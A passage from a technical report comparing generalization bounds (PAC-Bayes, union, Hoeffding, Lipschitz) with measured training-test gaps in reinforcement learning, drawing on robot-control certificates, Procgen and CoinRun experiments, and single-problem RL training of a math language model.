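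However, the network must still perform well with this noise in every weight. If it does so only for s up to 0.001, the divergence is 5,000 and the bound is 0.50. If training moves each weight by as much as s, the divergence is 500,000 and the bound is 5, which is vacuous. A small bound therefore requires a network whose decisions barely change when most of its weights change slightly. The bound needs no Lipschitz constant, because the noise smooths jumps in performance much as noise in the solver's objective does.

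The company can reduce the divergence by training a better prior on half of the sample and computing the bound on the other half. Tasdighi and colleagues apply this idea recursively to six portions of 3, 4, 6, 12, 25 and 50 episodes, using the distribution learned from the earlier portions as the prior for the next. On Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, their bound was about as tight as non-recursive bounds that used twice as much data.

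Tasdighi and colleagues bound the error in predicting a trained policy's future reward, rather than the policy's performance. They freeze the policy, run it for 100 episodes and train a second network to predict future reward from the current state. A policy that consistently performs badly could therefore still have a low error bound. They compared the bounds with errors on another 100 episodes, for five simulated robots. For fully trained policies, the correlation was above 0.9 in almost all cases. The inequalities assume independent observations, but observations a few steps apart in one episode share most of their future reward. Keeping only every third or fifth step reduces this dependence without removing it.

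### Robot controllers certified from sampled environments

Majumdar and colleagues certify the performance of robots in new environments. Each instance is an environment, such as a field of obstacles or an object to pick up. The sampled environments are drawn independently from an unknown distribution. All their certificates hold with 99% probability.

In the first example, a simulated vehicle drives at 2.5 metres per second among 20 to 40 cylinders and fails if it hits anything within five seconds. It measures distances along 20 rays and steers by a weighted sum of the inverse distances. The class contains 50 policies, the prior gives each the same probability, and training chooses new probabilities that minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. With 1,000 training environments, the certified upper bound on the collision rate was 0.121, and the measured rate in 100,000 new environments was 0.088.

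With 50 policies and a uniform prior, the divergence is between 0 and log 50, so a certificate of 0.121 implies a collision rate between about 0.072 and 0.080 on the training environments. The bound therefore allowed for a rise of 0.04 to 0.05 on new environments, while the actual rise was about 0.01. With 10,000 environments, the same calculation gives an allowed rise of 0.013 to 0.015 and an actual rise of at most about 0.002.

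The second class has ten continuous parameters. Majumdar and colleagues centred the prior on a hand-designed steering rule and trained on only 100 environments. The certified upper bound on the collision rate was 0.224, and the measured rate was 0.075. The net theorem does not apply because a tiny change in steering can turn a near miss into a collision. Even for a smooth score with L = 10 on the unit ball, its bound on the gap would be 0.65 with 100 environments.

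In the third example, a robot arm picks up objects using a depth image. An existing image-recognition network turns the image into 25,088 features, and training adjusts three further layers that choose the grasp. With 2,000 objects, the certificate guaranteed a success rate of 70.6%, and the policy succeeded on 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. Part of the difference arises because the success rate averaged over Q has no formula, so Majumdar and colleagues estimated it by drawing 1,000 sets of weights. For a failure rate near 0.18, the allowance for error in this estimate is about 0.05, regardless of the number of objects.

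A network of the same design, trained without the PAC-Bayes penalty, succeeded on about 78% of the test objects. Majumdar and colleagues attribute the lower score to overfitting. They add that plain training provides no guarantee, but one can be computed from the test results. With 1,000 held-out objects, the lower bound on the plain network's success rate is 73% at 99% confidence, which is higher than the PAC-Bayes guarantee for the policy trained with the penalty. The same calculation for that policy gives a lower bound of 77%.

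They also flew a small drone around obstacles in a netted hall, after training its policy on 1,000 simulated environments. The certificate guaranteed success in 88.6% of environments, and 18 of 20 real flights succeeded. Twenty flights are too few to test the certificate, since a drone with a true success rate of 70% would do this well about 4% of the time. The guarantee covers only the simulated drone.

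Majumdar and colleagues extend the method to new environments from a different distribution, provided that its divergence from the original is within a known limit. In their test, obstacles in the new environments had radii 0.11 metres larger on average. With 10,000 training environments, the certified collision rate was 0.185 and the measured rate was 0.080. Even an unlimited sample would only lower the certified rate to about 0.17, because the certificate covers every distribution within the limit.

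### The same 50 policies under a union bound

The list of 50 steering policies allows a direct comparison between PAC-Bayes and a uniform bound. Combining the kl inequality with a union over the list shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy's collision rate c and its sample rate ĉ satisfy

kl(ĉ‖c) ≤ log(50/δ) / n whenever c is above ĉ.

The PAC-Bayes bound has D(Q‖Q₀) + log(2√n/δ) where the union bound has log(50/δ). The divergence is never negative, so the union bound is tighter whenever 2√n is greater than 50, which is true when there are more than 625 environments.

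The best policy on the list also has a training collision rate no higher than that of any mixture of the 50, so on the same 1,000 environments, a union bound would certify that policy for a collision rate of at most 0.121. On the same 10,000 environments, the certified rate would be at most 0.096, again no worse than the published PAC-Bayes result. The union bound also certifies a single policy instead of a random choice among several.

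With 100 environments, PAC-Bayes can do better only if the divergence is below 0.92. A posterior that spreads its probability evenly over more than 20 of the 50 policies satisfies this. PAC-Bayes is much more useful for very long lists and continuous classes, where the divergence can be far smaller than the logarithm of the number of policies.

### Soft Actor-Critic

In *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026) compute certificates during training. They adapt Soft Actor-Critic, a method that trains a policy together with an estimate of its future rewards. The policy is a network with two hidden layers of 256 units and more than 65,000 weights, and Q is a normal distribution over these weights. The tasks include making four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d) run, walk or hop.

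Every 20,000 training steps, the algorithm collects 100 new episodes of 500 steps each. It uses one part of them to adjust Q and the other to compute the bound. Rewards lie between 0 and R, and a reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t, with γ = 0.99. For T episodes of H steps, the theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that the expected total reward is no lower than its estimate minus

R · √( τ · (1 − γ^(2H)) · (D(Q‖Q₀) + log(√2/δ)) / (T·(1 − γ²)) ).

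Here τ is a version of the mixing time, roughly the number of steps until the state no longer depends noticeably on where the robot started. The theorem needs τ because rewards within an episode depend on each other. The table shows the deduction as a share of the largest possible total reward, assuming all 100 episodes enter the bound and δ is 0.1, as in the experiments.

| Mixing time τ | Deduction if the divergence is 0 | Deduction if the divergence is 50 |
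|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3% | 10% |
| 100 | 12% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 37% | over 100% |

By the theorem's definition, τ is at least 4. Zitouni and colleagues also plot the certificate on HalfCheetah for assumed mixing times from 1 to 1,000, where 1 corresponds to McDiarmid's inequality for independent data. They describe the certificates as meaningful even for large values. In normal use, they estimate τ from how quickly the correlation between rewards fades. Because underestimating τ can invalidate the certificate, while overestimating it only loosens the certificate, they use the larger of a cautious starting value and the latest estimate.

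The estimated reward involves importance weights, because one policy produces the episodes and the bound concerns others drawn from Q. These weights can become enormous over 500 steps. Zitouni and colleagues show that a lower bound on the reward remains valid if the weights are capped. Because rewards are not negative, capping can only lower the estimate, so a lower bound on the capped value also holds for the true one.

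Two difficulties remain. The theorem assumes that changing one step affects the estimate by no more than that step's largest possible reward, but changing the last action can change the weight on the whole episode. The program also uses a different kind of weight, rescaled to sum to 1. If all the true weights are tiny, some rescaled weights will be larger than the true ones, so the argument for capping does not cover them. Steier similarly warns that bounds for linear models can give misleading confidence when people apply them to the features of a deep network.

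Zitouni and colleagues report the results as curves, in which the certified reward rises with the measured reward during training. On HalfCheetah, the certified reward becomes informative within 100,000 steps. The modified method performs about as well as ordinary Soft Actor-Critic on these tasks, so certification does not appear to reduce performance much. But the certified reward is the estimated reward minus the deduction, so it always lies below the estimate. The curves therefore show how large the deduction is and do not test whether the guarantee holds. A million training steps produce 50 certificates, each with a 10% chance of failure. For all 50 to hold with 90% probability, each would need δ = 0.002.

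The divergence term may be unnecessary here. The algorithm chooses Q before it accesses the episodes used in the bound, so those episodes are effectively held out. Under the theorem, Q itself can then be the prior, which makes the divergence zero.

An even simpler option is to freeze one policy and run it for 100 new episodes. These episodes are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to their total rewards without a mixing time or importance weights. At δ = 0.1, the deduction is 11% of the largest possible total reward. The theorem gives a smaller deduction only if τ is below about 85, even with zero divergence.

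### Random policies and single policies

A PAC-Bayes certificate covers a policy that draws its parameters from Q, and guarantees the policy's average performance over these draws. The table compares such certificates with a held-out certificate for a single network. The last column is the measured success rate minus the certified one, so it includes the bound's conservatism as well as any real gap in performance between training and new instances.

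| Policy | Size | Instances in the bound | Covers | Certified success | Measured success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, from a list | 50 policies | 100 | random policy | 0.822 | 0.913 | 0.091 |
| Steering, from a list | 50 policies | 1,000 | random policy | 0.879 | 0.912 | 0.033 |
| Steering, from a list | 50 policies | 10,000 | random policy | 0.904 | 0.917 | 0.013 |
| Steering, continuous | 10 parameters | 100 | random policy | 0.776 | 0.925 | 0.149 |
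| Drone | 100 policies | 1,000 | random policy | 0.886 | 0.90 (20 flights) | 0.014 |
| Grasping, PAC-Bayes | 3 trained layers | 2,000 | random policy | 0.706 | 0.820 | 0.114 |
| Grasping, plain training | 3 trained layers | 1,000 held out | single policy | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| Soft Actor-Critic | over 65,000 weights | up to 100 episodes | random policy | curves only | curves only | curves only |

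A single draw from Q can be much worse than the average. If the average collision rate is at most 0.121, up to half of the draws could still have a collision rate of 0.242 or more, by Markov's inequality. Using the policy at the centre of Q instead of a random draw does not solve this problem. For a million weights with s = 0.01, the noise vector has a typical length of 10, so with L = 10 the Lipschitz condition gives no useful limit on how much the two policies' performances differ.

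Majumdar and colleagues note that safety-critical uses may call for a deterministic policy, and they leave suitable bounds to future work. The company can get such a bound more easily by drawing a single θ from Q, freezing it and scoring it on 1,000 held-out instances, which certifies that policy to within 0.043.

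## Experiments that vary the number of training instances

Researchers can also use held-out instances to measure the gap directly. They train a policy on n instances, score it on fresh ones and repeat this for several values of n. They can then compare the resulting curve with a bound's prediction for the direction, rate and size of the gap.

Most experiments of this kind use video games with a level generator, and each level is an instance. A number called a seed fixes the layout of each level, so researchers can train on exactly n levels and test on others.

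### Mazes with regular and random rewards

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 small mazes. Agents earned reward by collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones, up to a maximum possible total of 2.1. Some agents used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, and others used a dense network, which connects every input to every unit.

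In a second version, a coin toss decided whether each object in a training maze kept its normal reward or had the sign reversed. The rewards then stayed the same each time the agent met that maze, so an agent could score well only by memorising. The table shows averages over the three agents with the best training scores.

| Training mazes | Regular rewards: training, both networks | Regular: test, dense | Regular: test, convolutional | Random rewards: training, convolutional | Random: test, convolutional |
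|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With regular rewards, the gap shrinks as n grows, as every bound in the earlier sections predicts. As with the population with hidden answers, a bound based only on the network and n cannot predict its size, because it has to cover both versions of the game. With 1,000 mazes, the convolutional network had a gap of 0.1 on regular mazes and about 2.1 on random ones. (The test mazes always had normal rewards, so the second figure includes a change of distribution. But the gap would also be large on new mazes with random rewards.)

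Zhang and colleagues also tried a larger convolutional network. It memorised more, reaching a training reward of 1.6 on 10,000 random mazes, compared with 1.2 for the smaller network. But after training on 100 regular mazes, its test reward was slightly better, at 1.4 compared with 1.2. A bound that grows with the number of weights would wrongly predict that the larger network generalises worse here.

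Overfitting was hard to detect without separate test mazes. When the researchers made agents repeat their previous action a quarter of the time, or start from random positions, overfitted agents still scored well on their training mazes.

### CoinRun

In CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, and a collision ends the level. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more on an unlimited supply. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. The researchers repeated the experiment five times with new training sets and scored each final agent over 10,000 episodes. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by a basic network with three convolutional layers and by a deeper one.

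| Training levels | Basic: training | Basic: test | Basic: gap | Deeper: training | Deeper: test | Deeper: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 17.1 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 4.9 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 |
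| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

The gap again shrinks as predicted, but not at the rate 1/√n. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 3.2 between 100 and 1,000 levels and 2.8 between 1,000 and 8,000. The actual factors were 1.4 and 4.7 for the basic network, and 2.5 and 15 for the deeper one. This does not contradict the bounds, since the learning curve for one distribution can fall faster than the worst case.

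Increasing n in this experiment also reduces how often the agent plays each level. The agent with unlimited levels encountered about 2 million of them. With a similar number of episodes, an agent with 100 levels plays each one about 20,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels plays each about 125 times. This drop in repetition may account for some of the reduction in the gap.

The bounds don't usefully estimate the size of the gap. Both networks have hundreds of thousands of weights, so the net theorem would be vacuous at every n in the table. The theorem also requires smooth scores, but in CoinRun a slightly late jump can be fatal. Sampling without replacement would not help, because the generator has 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) seeds and 16,000 levels are a negligible share of that population.

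With 500 training levels, Cobbe and colleagues reduced the gap using several methods, including dropout (switching off random units during training) and altering parts of the images. Forcing the agent to take occasional random actions helped more than either. A uniform bound over all possible weights is the same with or without dropout, so it cannot explain these differences.

### From five training instances to 64,000

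The number of training instances needed to close the generalization gap varies widely between tasks. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018), about 5 to 10 training seeds were enough for simple simulated control tasks. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) reports a narrow gap with at least 1,000 seeds in a complex dungeon game.

In RandomMazes, another game in the CoinRun study, the agent sees only the part of the maze around it. The gap was 24 percentage points with 1,000 levels, 12 with 16,000 and below 1 with 64,000. It therefore halved while n grew 16-fold, then fell by a factor of about 13 while n grew fourfold, so no curve proportional to 1/√n fits both parts.

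*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. Agents trained for 200 million steps on 100 to 100,000 levels per game. They overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost all the games, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. Larger networks scored better on new levels, even though doubling the channels in every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights. This is weaker evidence against bounds based on network size than the maze result is, because a higher test score can also come from a higher training score.

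In many of the games, the training score rose with the number of training levels n once n was large enough. This could not happen if training always found the best policy on the sample, because the expected best sample score cannot rise as n grows. A policy's average score over n levels equals the mean of the n averages that each leave out one level, so the highest score on the full sample is at most the mean of the highest scores on these smaller samples.

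The rise must come from training that stops short of the best sample score. On CoinRun-Platforms, a harder version of CoinRun, agents trained on 1,600 levels scored 10.4 in training and 8.9 on new levels, a gap of 1.5. With unlimited levels and three times as many steps, the same kind of agent reached about 20. The best policy in the class therefore scores at least that much on the population, and the expected best score on 1,600 levels is at least as high. Training fell short of it by at least 9.6, more than six times the measured gap. In the 2ε + α guarantee, α can therefore matter much more than the sampling error.

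A small gap can also mean that the agent has learned little, as Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues note for some of the Procgen games.

### Procgen in 2026

These experiments are six to eight years old. Procgen is still in use, often with a fixed number of levels. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), for example, trains on the first 200 levels of each game and tests on later ones. A comparison at one value of n can rank training methods, but it does not test a rate in n.

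*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) compares trained agents with an agent that acts at random. In the game Heist, an agent trained for longer in a different configuration averaged 6.94 on training levels, compared with 3.54 for random play. On new levels, the trained agent scored 3.00 and random play 3.15, a difference well within the error. The gap of 3.94 between training and new levels therefore reflects learning that did not transfer. An agent that improved on both sets of levels could have had the same gap.

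The gap also depended on how the agent chose its actions. When the Heist agent always took its most probable action instead of drawing one at random, the gap was 2.62. In Starpilot, the gap was about zero after 8 million steps and 2.11 after 25 million, although the two runs also used different numbers of parallel copies of the game. A bound that depends only on n and the network would be the same for both runs.

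### Smoothness and network size

Wang and colleagues bound the gap by a Lipschitz constant times √(d/n) and tested two of the bound's factors in a simulation. The next state was a fixed linear function of the state, the action and random noise. They trained on 128 episodes of 128 steps and tested on another 128. The number and length of the episodes stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't test the rate in n or the effect of the horizon.

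To vary smoothness, they changed the temperature of the policy's last layer. A higher temperature makes the actions respond less sharply to the state. From the lowest temperature to the highest, their measure of the policy's Lipschitz constant fell from 2.2 million to 33,000, a factor of 67. The gap fell from 0.554 to 0.471, or by 15%. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the measurements agree with the theorem.)

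The theorem predicts the direction of the effect but greatly overstates its size. If the bound depended on the square root of the constant's logarithm, as a single-net bound does, the predicted fall would be about 16%. The close match with the measured fall is probably luck, because most of that fall came between the two lowest temperatures and the measure leaves out the environment.

In the second test, the number of weights varied and each gap was an average over 100 trials.

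| Weights | Measured gap | √d relative to the smallest network |
|---|---|---|
| 65,600 | 0.204 | 1.0 |
| 131,300 | 0.183 | 1.4 |
| 263,200 | 0.214 | 2.0 |
| 583,400 | 0.336 | 3.0 |
| 1.1 million | 0.418 | 4.1 |

Except at the first step, the gap grows as the network gets larger, but more slowly than √d. The theorem predicts this direction, which is the opposite of what happened with 100 regular mazes. The theorem does not predict the size of the gap in either test, because the Lipschitz measure alone is above 30,000 and √(d/n) is 23 even for the smallest network.

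### When the test instances come from elsewhere

Each curve of gap against n describes one training method on one distribution, and another method could overfit far more on the same levels. The curve cannot show the uniform gap, which also covers policies that training never produces. If the test levels come from the same generator as the training levels, it also cannot show how a change in the generator would affect the gap.

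Wang and colleagues classify the gap in CoinRun as mostly external error because they treat the training levels and the test levels as different environments. This report treats each level as an instance, which makes the gap ordinary sampling error. External error would arise if, for example, the test levels had new kinds of obstacles.

They tested the effect of such errors by changing their own simulator after training. Shifting the transitions by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 produced gaps of 11, 451, 8,260 and 73,300. Shifting the starting state by the same amounts left the gap between 0.48 and 0.66, about what it was with no shift. The theorem predicts the direction of this difference, because an error in the transitions recurs at every step.

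Lyu and colleagues tested a related bound on simulated robots that act from camera images. They trained agents with six methods against a plain background, then changed the colours or replaced the background with moving video. Their bound implies that the loss in performance is small if the image processor gives similar outputs for the original and altered images and the policy does not react strongly to the remaining difference. To check this, they altered the images from recorded runs and measured how much the processed image and the action changed.

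The results mostly went in the predicted direction. DrQ, which usually does badly with new backgrounds, generally showed the largest changes in its processed images, and the three methods that usually do best showed small ones. But on a task in which the robot only has to stand, DrQ's processed images sometimes changed less than those of stronger methods, and with the easier videos DrQ scored 873 against 795 for SVEA, normally one of the strongest. Lyu and colleagues attribute some of these exceptions to how sharply DrQ's policy reacts to small changes. They did not vary the number of training episodes or compute the bound, so the experiments do not test how quickly the bound shrinks with more episodes or how large it is.

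They also plot the change in action against the change in processed image for 10,000 pairs of states, as evidence that the policies are Lipschitz. The largest ratio was finite, but this is true of any finite set of distinct points, so the test would have given a finite ratio even if the policies were not Lipschitz.

The choice of training instances can matter as much as their number when the test instances are of a different kind. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained a language model on 20,000 programming problems, either all of one type or spread over four types. Training on four types led to better results on mathematics problems, which were in neither training set. A bound that depends only on n would be the same for both training sets.

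### Training on a single problem

Reinforcement learning can improve a language model with far fewer training problems. The model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions with correct answers more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a single problem, repeated throughout training. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

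After training on a single problem, the model's score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached after training on 1,209 problems that included this one. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% for the full set. Within 100 training steps, the model solved the training problem almost every time, but its test scores kept improving for more than a thousand further steps. Eventually, its solutions to the training problem turned into unreadable text in several languages, while its solutions to test problems stayed readable and accurate.

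One of the best training problems asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. Before training, the model could usually do everything except the last step, taking the cube root of 2,048. The cube root is about 12.7, which the model already gave in 58% of its attempts, but the official answer was 12.8. The model therefore had little new mathematics to learn from this problem.

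Experiments with other answers and rewards point the same way. Each figure is the best MATH500 score during training.

| Training on the wind problem | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% |
| Reward for the official answer, 12.8 | 74.8% |
| Reward for the more accurate answer, 12.7 | 73.4% |
| Reward for a wrong answer, 4 | 57.0% |
| Reward for an absurd answer, 929,725 | 64.4% |
| No reward, only an incentive for varied output | 63.4% |

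Even without a reward for any answer, the score rose by 27 points, partly because of format. The untrained model sometimes repeated a meaningless word and never gave a final answer, so it failed problems it might have solved. Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement from some training problems, and a similarly large part of the improvement from the full set, to better formatting. Training on the wind problem gave a clear further gain.

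They interpret the result as evidence that the model already had much of the necessary skill before this training. The results for other models fit this explanation. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved only from 40.8% to 45.8% when trained on the same problem, but training on the full set did no better, at 43.2%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single problem designed to combine several subjects improved results in physics, chemistry and biology as well as mathematics, and did better than training on larger sets. It attributes these gains to the skills the problem requires.

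These results are consistent with a uniform bound. For one policy fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality with n = 1 and δ = 0.05 gives √(3.69/2) ≈ 1.36, which is vacuous because the gap cannot exceed 1. Allowing for a choice between policies would only loosen it. The bound is therefore compatible with the 26-point gap between a perfect score on the training problem and 73.6% on the test. More attempts at the same problem would not tighten the bound, because n would still be 1.

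Learning can also succeed when the bound is vacuous. Suppose training only has to choose between two existing habits, one that solves 74% of problems and one that solves 36%, independently of each other. On a single random problem, the better habit alone succeeds with probability 0.47 and the worse one alone with probability 0.09. One problem is weak evidence, but if only one habit solves it, that habit is usually the better one. Most of the information about how to solve problems came from the earlier training, which is not included in n = 1.

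To choose the single problem, the researchers first trained on all 1,209 problems and ranked them by how much the model's success rate varied during that run, so the result drew on more data than that one problem. The choice of problem was not critical, since many from the middle and bottom of the ranking also raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points or more. The researchers also used the test scores to choose which checkpoint to report, which makes those scores slightly too high.

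A uniform bound is useful here because it can be applied to the test problems instead of the training problem. If we treat the 500 test problems as independent draws and suppose there were 100 checkpoints, the union bound limits the error of every checkpoint's score to 0.091. The chosen model's true performance is then at least 64%, far above its initial 36%.
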